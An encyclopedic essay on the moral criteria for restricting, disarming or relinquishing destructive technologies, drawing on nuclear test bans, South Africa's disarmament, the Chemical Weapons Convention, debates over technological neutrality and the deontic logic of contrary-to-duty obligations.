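# Moral criteria for restricting a destructive technology

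## What it means to restrict, disarm or give up a technology

Moral criteria for restricting a destructive technology are the conditions under which people ought to limit, disarm or abandon a technology because of the harm it does or threatens. Philosophers, religious teachers and diplomats have argued over such criteria mainly for weapons, especially nuclear weapons, and lately for artificial intelligence (AI). These arguments usually concern a technology that benefits people, such as a research reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals, but that has also begun to do great harm or that somebody has good reason to think will do so. The duty to act might fall on the inventor, the owner, the government or a rival government, and the action might be anything from fitting a safety valve to giving up the technology entirely.

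### From design rules to giving it up

A restriction is any binding limit on making, holding, transferring or using a technology. Over the past eighty years, governments have tried nearly every level of restriction on nuclear technology.

The mildest restriction is a design standard, which lets anyone build and use a technology provided they build it a certain way. For example, a power reactor must have a containment building to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Bomb-makers have design standards too. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, records that South African engineers took from December 1982 to August 1987 to get from a first deliverable prototype to an approved production model. Most of the delay went into proving that the weapon would be safe in storage, delivery and accidents, a standard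 that protected the people guarding it but not its potential targets.

A limit on use lets owners keep a technology but bars them from doing certain things with it. Under the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963, Centre for International Law text), the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States gave up nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. They could still build bombs and test them underground, so long as no radioactive debris from the tests crossed the border. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would also ban underground tests, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the treaty had 179 parties at the start of September 2026, but that nine of the 44 were still not parties, including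 the United States, Russia and China.

Limits on access and transfer determine who may have a technology at all. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in return for promises from the states that have them. The non-nuclear states also accept "safeguards", which *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a reference page from the American non-profit NTI, defines as a system of accounting, containment, surveillance and inspections.

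A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The largest nuclear powers have kept a voluntary moratorium on nuclear test explosions since the 1990s. Judged by the number of tests, it has worked well, since fewer than a dozen of the more than 2,000 tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. But a government can end a voluntary moratorium by declaration. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), President Trump said at the end of 2025 that he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny this, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. By September 2026, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026)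 was describing the moratorium as in doubt.

A ban on possession makes it a breach merely to hold the object. Parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile the weapons, according to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). States adopted it by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no state that owns nuclear weapons has joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says that the treaty will not by itself eliminate any weapons, and that its value lies in the norm against using them.

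Dismantling means taking apart what already exists, and is the core of disarmament in the ordinary sense. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and then opened its sites to inspectors. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the dismantling committee, called South Africa the only state to have discarded its nuclear weapons on its own initiative and then joined the NPT.

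Relinquishment goes further still and means giving up the technology altogether, including future work on it. South Africa went only part of the way, giving up nuclear weapons but keeping its nuclear industry. A 1993 act made it a crime for its citizens to help develop a nuclear weapon, but the country kept its nuclear power station. Stumpf mentions that by 1995 engineers were building a prototype for enriching uranium by laser, for civil fuel and under inspection, in the same building that had held the high-enrichment machinery.

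Restrictions can be ranked only roughly from mild to strict. A six-month halt to all work in a field may burden its users more than a permanent ban on one use that few of them wanted.

### What "ban it" refers to

Each of these measures also needs a target, and what a ban means depends on its target. A government can target an application, a device, a capability, a piece of knowledge, or the competition to build the technology.

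A technology's applications are the most natural target for restriction, but they are often the hardest to observe. South Africa's bomb began as a mining project. In 1971 a minister approved secret research into nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, which the United States was also studying at the time. The IAEA dates the switch to a weapons programme to 1974, whereas Stumpf says the official purpose stayed peaceful until about 1977. Since even people with access to the files disagree by three years about when the application changed, an outsider enforcing a ban on military uses alone would have had little evidence to work with. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by covering both weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion".

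It is difficult to say when a device has been destroyed. In South Africa, IAEA inspectors defined a part as destroyed if nobody could any longer measure or reproduce its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. They applied a similar test to two shafts in the Kalahari desert, dug for underground explosions, which South Africa filled with sand and concrete. The definition is sensible, but it makes the value of destroying a device depend on how quickly and cheaply the owner could build another, which depends on what else the owner has kept.

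South Africa kept quite a lot, as the separate fates of the programme's parts show.

| Part of the programme | What South Africa did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium cores | Melted them down and returned the metal to the civil nuclear corporation by September 1991 | The uranium, under inspection |
| Other sensitive parts | Cut, melted or detonated them | Some wholly or partly destroyed parts, still there in April 1993 |
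| Design documents | Destroyed most of them by 23 March 1993 | Some drawings, photographs and archive records |
| Machine tools | Decontaminated them | The tools, for commercial work |
| Skills | Outlawed their use for weapons | The engineers' know-how |

President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament the day after the main destruction of documents ended. In the *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he assured members that all the hardware and design information was gone. This was not quite true, since inspectors who arrived the next month still found drawings and components that they wanted destroyed. The uranium that South Africa kept matters more than these leftovers. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) put the remaining stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material, and NTI estimates 50 to 60 kilograms for each of the old bombs,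 so the country still had enough for roughly six. De Klerk had a good reason to keep the uranium, because it could also be used to make medical isotopes. A ban on the capability to make bombs, rather than just on the bombs, would have had to remove the uranium too.

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon is harder to remove than the material. Stumpf concluded that any reasonably advanced industrial country could enrich uranium and build a simple bomb, and that South Africa had done so for about 200 million dollars over ten years. Burning the drawings makes a second attempt harder but doesn't rule it out. It can also hinder other measures. According to South African History Online, the loss of the records made it harder for inspectors to account for the uranium.

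Knowledge can also be partly public. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, sets out eight grades of availability for risky software, from a bare idea through detailed papers, trained models and source code to a finished product that anyone can use. Each step lowers the skill a malicious user needs. A researcher who describes a result but withholds the working code therefore restricts knowledge without coming close to banning it.

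Finally, a measure can aim at the race itself. The preamble of the 1963 treaty includes the aims of ending the arms race and removing the incentive to produce weapons. Leo XIV (2026), in his address at the *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas”*, used "disarmed" in a related sense when he asked for AI to be freed from the logic of domination. No participant can end a race alone, but it can drop out, as South Africa did. De Klerk's account of that decision gives little support to the hope that moral argument moves governments. He told parliament that a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave and the end of the Cold War had made the deterrent "superfluous", and that it was also an obstacle to foreign relations. He justified the decision by the national interest. It was no less right for that, but it is weak evidence that a state would disarm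 while it still felt threatened.

### Judging by results, duties and intentions

Whether a state ought to disarm even then depends on what makes an act right or wrong. Ethical theories divide mainly over whether it is the act's outcomes or the duties it keeps or breaks. Atmospheric nuclear testing illustrates this division. Tina Cordova, who campaigns for people living downwind of the first atomic test, held in New Mexico in 1945, told the UN in 2026 that her family had suffered from cancer in every generation since, and that nobody had ever warned them of the danger.

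An outcome-based view, or consequentialism, compares the possible results of each available choice, weighted by their probability. On such a view, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. It weighs the illnesses downwind against whatever security the tests provided, and if underground tests would have served nearly as well, the atmospheric ones were wrong. A duty-based view starts from what people owe one another. On this view, Cordova's family had a claim against being exposed without warning, and a benefit to somebody else does not cancel that claim.

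Both views are difficult to apply to new technology. The first depends on forecasts that may not exist, and it can justify sacrificing a few people if enough others gain. The second requires an account of which risks violate a right. A right against all risks that people haven't agreed to would forbid driving, since nearly every useful machine imposes some small risk of this kind.

One way to ease the second problem is to treat most duties as pro tanto, meaning that they have weight but stronger reasons can outweigh them. The idea goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the phrase "prima facie duty" in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help at a road accident has acted rightly, but still owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a government might have good reason to keep a dangerous technology running and still owe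 warnings or compensation to the people it endangers. The legal duties in the 1963 treaty can also be outweighed, since a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The 2017 treaty sounds absolute by comparison, but it also has a withdrawal clause.

The doctrine of double effect adds intention as a criterion. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, argued that a man defending himself may strike a blow that kills his attacker, provided he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard modern version with four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the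 harm. The usual illustration compares two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One kills them to break the enemy's morale, which the doctrine forbids. The other hits a military target and foresees the deaths without intending them, which the doctrine may allow.

The doctrine says only that unintended harm may be permissible, though readers often take it to excuse all such harm. The New Mexico test did not depend on anyone falling ill, so the fallout was a side effect. The testers still needed a serious enough reason. Most versions of the doctrine, including the one that the political philosopher Michael Walzer defended in 1977, also required them to accept some burden themselves to reduce the harm, and giving a warning would have been an easy first step.

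Critics object that it is hard to tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect when it is very closely tied to the plan, and the encyclopedia reports no clear resolution. Many consequentialists would drop the distinction, since the victims die either way. The distinction survives in arguments about technology because it separates a device whose function is to kill from one that kills when something goes wrong.

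While these ideas concern what an agent may do, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), concerns when others may stop the agent. It holds that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to other people, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Under this principle, whoever wants a restriction must justify it. Mill also insisted that harm to others does not always justify a restriction, because preventing the harm may do more damage than the harm itself.

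Mill's harm principle was about individuals, and applying it to states changes whom it protects. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty let a government explode nuclear bombs underground as long as the radioactive debris stayed within its borders, which is roughly the harm principle with countries in place of persons. The treaty gave some protection to the Soviet Union's neighbours and much less to the Soviet citizens who lived near Semipalatinsk, the site of 456 tests.

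A complete criterion would have to settle several questions that the nuclear record leaves open. It must define what counts as destructive, given that the same uranium can be used in a reactor or a bomb, and specify what event or finding triggers the duty to act. It must set how much evidence is enough when the harm has not happened yet, and how strict a measure that evidence can justify. It must also specify whether it binds every state at once or one state that acts before its rivals. Unless the restriction is permanent, the criterion must include the conditions for ending it.

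## What makes a technology destructive

People call a technology destructive in at least four senses, and each supports a different kind of restriction.

Some technologies are made to destroy. An artillery shell full of sarin, a nerve agent that kills mainly by stopping the victim's breathing, has no other use, so a government that bans its possession deprives people of almost nothing useful. But German chemists discovered sarin in 1938 while looking for insecticides, and related research produced a family of pesticides for farmers. The shell's destructive purpose is therefore a good reason to ban shells and stocks of sarin, but not the chemistry behind them.

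Other technologies are destructive only in the sense that they can be used to destroy. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but in April 1915 German troops opened thousands of cylinders of it near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Chlorine is a dual-use technology, meaning that it serves both peaceful and destructive purposes. Hagendorff says the same of many machine learning applications. A total ban on chlorine would probably cause more deaths from dirty water than it prevented from gas. This sense of "destructive" supports limits on use, quantity and who may buy.

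Leaded petrol was destructive in ordinary use. Fuel companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Motorists burned the fuel as its makers intended, and the exhaust damaged children's brains. A rule against misuse would not have prevented this. Governments had to change the product itself, and they ended its sale for cars country by country, finishing with Algeria in 2021. The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer also did their harm in ordinary use.

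A technology can also be destructive by making a dangerous contest more likely, even if it never injures anyone directly. Missile defence is the usual example. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the weakened reply, so its rival builds more missiles or plans to fire early. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed a treaty in 1972 to limit their defences, which the United States left thirty years later. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) described the underlying danger in *Can we survive technology?*, warning that even minor nuclear inventions could prove decisive before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. This sense of "destructive" supports limits that rivals accept together, since the harm comes from the gap between their capabilities.

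Nuclear weapons are destructive in several of these senses. They are made to destroy, their tests made people downwind ill, and they can tempt a frightened government to strike first. Anyone who calls a technology destructive to justify a particular measure therefore has to say which sense they mean.

### Whether a technology can be bad in itself

Philosophers have long disputed whether moral judgements apply to technologies. According to the neutrality thesis, only people's uses of a technology are good or bad. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. In his encyclical, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI is neutral in this way.

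Joseph Pitt is one of the few philosophers who defend the neutrality of technology at length, in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). According to Heyndels, in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), Pitt argues that if artefacts contained moral values, people could identify those values by observation, and they can't. Looking at roads and bridges, Pitt sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and bridges don't endorse anything. Heyndels objects that this definition settles the dispute in advance, because a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not their endorsement of it.

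Heyndels' main reply is that an artefact is more than its physical properties. A hammer's mass and dimensions leave out that it is for driving nails, and without knowing that, nobody could tell a good hammer from a broken one. People can find out what an artefact is for by ordinary research, as when historians study what its designers wanted and sociologists study what it does in a community. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies evil when its designers' purpose and most of its actual uses are both evil, as with the gas chambers of the Holocaust.

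A technology's purpose can also change. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others used it for that, which partly explains why it stayed in production. Heyndels holds that an artefact's moral character may change when most of its uses do. A technology can also do harm without bad intentions, and leaded petrol is a better example of this than any weapon. In 2009 an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and Heyndels considers such products unfair even if their makers meant well.

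Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the best-known attack on neutrality, predates Pitt's defence of it. In *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists dismissed the title question as a blunder when he first posed it. He argued in the essay that artefacts can have politics in two ways. First, a design can settle a social conflict in somebody's favour. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and black people who relied on them. Second, a technology may need a certain kind of political order to work at all. The atom bomb was his clearest case, because keeping one safely requires a strict chain of command.

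Historians have since disputed the bridge story, and Heyndels cites work by Bernward Joerges that challenges the evidence for Moses' motive. This weakens the example more than the argument, because Pitt claims that artefacts cannot embody values in any legitimate sense, and a single possible counterexample would refute that claim even if nobody ever built it. Pitt's better answer is that even a bridge built out of spite means different things to different people, and that the spite belongs to the planner. This answer works somewhat less well for the bomb. People do choose to keep it under strict command, but any owner who wants to avoid an accidental war has much the same reason to do so, whatever the owner's politics.

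The neutrality thesis, that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, appears to imply that only uses should be restricted. According to an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, this view appeals to engineers because it seems to free them from responsibility for what others do with their inventions, and because it favours open innovation with the consequences left to users. The same reasoning appears in the gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people, which Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* connects with the lobby's opposition to gun control. The same page gives the opposing view that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly.

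Restricting a technology can be justified even if the technology is morally neutral. Suppose Pitt is right that a machine gun has no moral character. A government might still find that it cannot catch murderers in time, and that controlling the guns prevents more murders than punishing the shooters. Mill's harm principle would then justify the restriction because it prevents harm, even if the guns themselves cannot be blamed.

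Rejecting neutrality settles just as little. A counterexample can show that some artefacts embody bad values without showing that chlorine or a language model does. Even if one does, the remedy may be a better design. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) argue against Pitt and in favour of Value Sensitive Design, in which engineers consider moral values while they build a thing. Their argument supports design standards more readily than bans. Heyndels, too, holds that people are the proper targets of blame. The dispute matters more for inventors, who can no longer disclaim all responsibility, than for legislators.

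### Weapons unlawful by nature

The law of war treats a weapon as unlawful by nature if its normal, intended use would break the law. Other weapons can still be used unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains two general tests for whether a weapon is unlawful by nature.

One test is whether a weapon is indiscriminate, which puts civilians at risk. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of balloons carrying bombs, which drifted across the Pacific on the wind, so the people who launched them could not aim at a military target. One of the balloons killed a pregnant woman and five children on an outing in Oregon.

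The other test protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In 1868 a group of states renounced small exploding bullets, reasoning that an ordinary bullet already puts a man out of action and that an explosion inside him adds only pain or certain death. The test weighs the injury against the military advantage, so a horrible weapon can pass if no milder one would be as effective.

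Design matters a good deal under these rules. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not cover blindness as a side effect of a lawful military laser, such as a rangefinder. A blinded soldier may find this distinction unconvincing, but it closely follows the doctrine of double effect and relies on Heyndels' point that people can establish what a device is for.

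Nuclear weapons are the hard case. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of them. The court gave no simple answer in its advisory opinion of July 1996. The judges found no treaty or custom that banned nuclear weapons completely. They rejected the argument that the old ban on poison covered nuclear weapons, because states had understood that ban to mean weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and radiation poisoning is not the main purpose of a nuclear weapon.

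The judges then applied the general tests and observed that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons in space or time. They said that using these weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law protecting civilians and soldiers. Britain had argued that a low-yield weapon might hit warships on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area and kill few civilians. The court noted that no state defending such limited use had given the precise circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would stay limited. But the judges said they lacked the facts to conclude that every use would break the law.

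In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this central finding, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought all use was unlawful.

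The opinion shows that judging a weapon's nature depends heavily on which uses count. If one conceivable lawful use is enough to make a weapon acceptable, nuclear weapons pass, because one could be used against a warship on the empty ocean. They look much worse if the test concerns the uses that states actually plan for, which have included strikes on or near cities. The exception for survival is also hard to justify, because a state's desperation does not make fallout easier to aim and so cannot change whether the weapon is indiscriminate. Desperation could at most excuse a state for using an unlawful weapon, and the court did not go that far. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

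### How the chemical ban treats chlorine

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. A list of poisons would not work as a definition, because too many poisons are useful and chemists can always make new ones. Under the convention's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and domestic policing.

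A waterworks that treats ten thousand cubic metres of water a day, with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre, needs 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, or a little over seven tonnes a year. Chlorine is toxic, so the rule applies to it. But the purpose is peaceful, chlorine is a normal chemical for the job, and a few months' supply is a sensible stock, so its chlorine cylinders are not chemical weapons.

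Suppose the same waterworks holds 500 tonnes. That would last it 68 years, so the manager can no longer explain the stock by saying it is all for drinking water. If the store contained sarin instead, the type would be wrong at any quantity, because nobody treats water with nerve agent. And if an air force takes two of the waterworks' ordinary cylinders to drop on a block of flats, they become chemical weapons even though their contents are the same. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the convention, concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had done something similar in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people they identified by name.

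The criterion combines elements from both sides of the neutrality dispute. It follows Pitt's side in treating the same molecule as acceptable or not depending on human purposes. But the convention bans developing, making and holding chemical weapons as well as using them, so a government can act before any gas is released. The type and quantity of a chemical provide evidence about intentions, which are otherwise easy to lie about. The convention also covers shells and other devices specifically designed to poison people, even when empty, because their design is sufficient evidence of intent.

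Another advantage of the rule is that it covers chemicals its drafters had never heard of. The nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on any of the convention's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection, but it was still a chemical weapon. Whether a chemical is allowed can also depend on the purpose for which it is used. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

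For chemicals with large civilian uses, the criterion defines the offence well but prevents it much less reliably, because violations are hard to detect. Chlorine is on none of the lists because inspectors could not follow every cylinder, so the first clear evidence of a forbidden purpose may be an attack.

### Tools with only bad uses

A simpler rule would be to reject only tools that have no good use. The security expert Bruce Schneier suggested something like it in 2000, when he wrote that he could accept tools with both good and bad uses but disliked "tools that only have bad uses". Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, finds the rule plausible but points out that it takes little imagination to find a good use for almost anything. He suggests, for example, that there would have been a duty to use poison if it had been the only way to remove Hitler.

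Real cases support his point. Nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, became one of the first chemotherapy drugs after doctors at Yale tried it on a cancer patient in 1942. Laboratories need small amounts of sarin to test gas masks and detectors. Taken literally, Schneier's rule would therefore permit nerve agents, or at least give anyone who wanted to keep them an easy excuse.

Schneier's rule works better if it takes account of quantity and access. A laboratory testing masks does not need a thousand tonnes of sarin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention reflects this by capping each state's total holdings of the most dangerous listed agents at one tonne. The useful version of the rule is therefore to reject whatever part of a technology no good use requires, which is nearly all of it for sarin but very little for chlorine.

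Müller reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge. He starts from an extreme case, a method for killing all life on Earth at once. Using it would always be wrong, so spreading it is also wrong unless there is some further reason to do so. He admits that this argument won't persuade anyone who ranks free information above the lives at risk, and that it doesn't cover ordinary bombs and poisons, which have rare good uses. For those he recommends confining the information to a "select few", such as doctors who treat poisoning and technicians who defuse bombs.

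Müller's reason for urgency is what Schneier calls technique propagation. A few specialists who can cheat a payphone are a nuisance, but a program that lets everyone make free calls is a serious problem because its users need no skill. Müller thinks that nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they need scarce materials and equipment, and that terrorists would already have used one if they could download it like software. The argument is strongest where information is most of what someone needs, and weaker where they also need factories and materials.

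It also has practical problems. In 2002 the German railway operator tried to suppress two magazine articles on how to sabotage train lines. Three search engines removed their links when asked, and a Dutch court ruled against two internet providers that had refused to cooperate, but by then the magazine had mirror sites. Somebody also has to choose the select few, and the most knowledgeable defenders are potentially the most dangerous attackers, as Müller concedes of computer security experts.

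### Von Neumann's objection

All these criteria assume that people can restrict the harmful part of a technology and keep the rest. Von Neumann, who had worked on the atom bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, called this a "pseudosolution" in 1955. He believed the danger lay in technological power itself, and that the more useful a technique was, the more it could destabilise the world.

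He gave several reasons against banning a dangerous technology. The parts of science and technology are so intertwined that permanently suppressing one would eventually mean stopping all progress. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Officials had managed to keep military science secret for perhaps five years at a time, but a ban would have to last. Whoever broke it would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so it would need enforcement everywhere. A world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the nations had already settled their quarrels. Most important, he thought, a ban on invention went against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. People would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened.

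In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) replies that a temporary separation may be enough, because if AI might soon transform society, even the several years that von Neumann thought feasible could be very valuable. This is persuasive when a defence is on its way, such as a vaccine or a better detector. If none is coming, a five-year delay only postpones the danger, though that is still worth something to the people who live through those years.

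The chemical weapons ban is a more direct test, and it refutes von Neumann's claim that suppressing one technology would require stopping them all. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that member states had declared, some 72,000 tonnes, while the chemical industry went on producing tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year. Because useful and harmful chemistry overlap, the convention left the shared chemistry alone and banned the weapons, the stockpiles and the hostile purpose. It also did not depend on secrecy, which von Neumann thought would fail within five years. The recipe for sarin had been public for decades when members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made their own and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

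He also overestimated how much authority a ban needs. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, is not a world government, yet 193 states have joined the convention. But he was right that someone would cheat, as Syria did after joining in 2013. He was also partly right about disasters. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, but took almost seventy more years to agree to give up their stocks.

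Chemical weapons may also have been unusually easy to give up. Gas drifts with the wind, and trained troops with masks and suits can survive much of it, so generals lost less by giving it up than they would by giving up nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can ban a weapon while allowing peaceful uses of related technology, but they may not do so when they believe they need the weapon.

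Von Neumann would probably have taken that as support for his own remedy. In the last part of the essay, which appears in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), he wrote that eliminating war would be far more satisfactory than prohibiting technology. But he doubted that the horror of the last war would restrain people for long, because the revulsion after 1918 had faded so quickly. The only remedy left was a long series of small, correct decisions. The general-purpose criterion works in much the same way, since somebody has to keep judging each stock of chemicals by its purpose and amount for as long as it exists.

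## When a duty to restrict begins and ends

A duty to restrict a destructive technology is a conditional duty: if condition C holds, agent A ought to apply measure R until exit condition E is met. Deciding that the technology is destructive does not by itself oblige any particular agent to act. For example, if instruments show that a dam wall is moving (C), the operator (A) ought to lower the reservoir (R) until engineers have repaired and checked the wall (E). The event or finding that brings the duty into force is its trigger.

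A duty to restrict a technology tends to fail if one of its parts is missing. If nobody has specified who must act, everyone can agree that something must be done and wait for somebody else to do it. If nobody has specified the conditions for ending the restriction, it may continue after the danger has passed, or lapse when people get tired of it. Permissions can also depend on conditions. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the American atom bomb because he feared a German one, and left the project when he learned that Germany was not building any.

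### Two readings of "if it becomes destructive, restrict it"

The sentence "If a technology is destructive, it ought to be restricted" can mean that a duty to restrict the technology arises only once it becomes destructive. It can also mean that people have a duty all along to make sure that the technology is never both destructive and unrestricted, which they can meet by restricting it or by stopping it from becoming destructive. Logicians write O for "it ought to be that" and trace the difference to how much of the sentence O covers. If C stands for "the technology is destructive" and R for "the technology is restricted", the duty that arises later is C → O(R), and the standing duty is O(C → R).

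If the companies that first sold leaded petrol had a duty to restrict it only once it did harm, they could sell it and wait for evidence of poisoning. A standing duty would already have given them a reason to prefer ethanol, which engineers knew also prevented knocking. The standing duty is therefore more useful to designers, who still have a choice, but a company can claim for years to be complying with it by working on prevention. Outsiders can tell when a restriction is overdue if the duty has a definite starting point.

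A duty to restrict a technology is easy to avoid if it depends on a test result rather than on the danger itself. A laboratory that promises to restrict a virus "if our tests show that it spreads through the air" can keep its promise by never running the tests. Anyone whose duty to restrict depends on a finding therefore also needs a duty to investigate.

### Chisholm's puzzle

A duty to disarm often exists only because somebody has already done wrong by building the weapon. Logicians call a duty of this kind contrary-to-duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as the duty to apologise to a friend you have hurt. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to state without contradiction. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. Here are his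 four sentences for a weapon that a state should not have built, where b stands for "the state builds the weapon" and d for "the state hires a crew to dismantle it":

1. The state ought not to build the weapon: O(¬b).
2. It ought to be that if the state does not build the weapon, it does not hire a crew to dismantle it: O(¬b → ¬d).
3. If the state builds the weapon, it ought to hire a crew to dismantle it: b → O(d).
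4. The state builds the weapon: b.

Nothing seems wrong with this list. Someone who thinks South Africa should never have built its bombs could accept all four sentences about it, since paying a crew to dismantle bombs would waste money if there were no bombs.

The trouble comes from two principles of standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of "ought". The first is that if it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q. Applied to sentences 1 and 2, this gives O(¬d), so the state ought not to hire the crew. But sentences 3 and 4 give O(d) by ordinary reasoning, so the state ought to hire it. Together these results violate the second principle, that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to a 1999 volume on the logic of norms, call the inference from sentences 1 and 2 deontic detachment,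 because it draws a duty from a duty, and the inference from sentences 3 and 4 factual detachment, because it draws a duty from a fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains why rewording the sentences doesn't help. If sentence 3 takes the same form as sentence 2, it becomes O(b → d), and the contradiction disappears. But the new sentence follows from sentence 1 alone, and so does "it ought to be that if the state builds the weapon, it sells it to the highest bidder". In standard deontic logic, what ought to be is whatever is true in every ideal world. No ideal world contains the weapon, so anything can follow "if the state builds it". Rewriting sentence 2 to match sentence 3 fails too, because the result follows trivially from sentence 4. The same problem affects the standing reading of "if it becomes destructive, restrict it". If the technology should never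 have become destructive, that reading is automatically true and gives no guidance once the technology is destructive.

One of the most popular repairs treats "ought, given that" as a single idea rather than a combination of "ought" and "if". McNamara and Prakken describe a version by Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, which ranks possible worlds from better to worse. The state ought to dismantle its weapon, given that it has built one, if it does so in the best of the worlds where it has built one. In the best worlds overall, it has neither weapon nor crew. These two claims are about different sets of worlds, so they don't conflict. But the ranking alone never yields an unconditional duty to dismantle, even after the weapon exists.

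Daniel Rönnedal's system, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fills this gap by adding time, so that a duty can hold at one time and not at another. While the state can still refrain from building the weapon, it has a duty not to build it, and so not to hire the crew. Once it has built the weapon and that can't be undone, it has a duty to dismantle it. The state never has both duties at once. This solution is less convincing when the second duty must be carried out before the first is breached. Logicians still disagree about what should replace the standard system, though hardly any now defend its treatment of Chisholm's sentences.

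In a related puzzle by James Forrester, a man ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose, similarly, that a state ought not to use a nuclear weapon, but that if it does, it ought to use a small one. If it goes ahead, it apparently ought to use a small nuclear weapon, which implies that it ought to use a nuclear weapon. Timing does not solve this puzzle, because the state uses the weapon and chooses its size together, so the duties cannot apply one after the other. The reply has to be that a duty conditional on using a nuclear weapon never becomes an unconditional duty, even when the state uses one.

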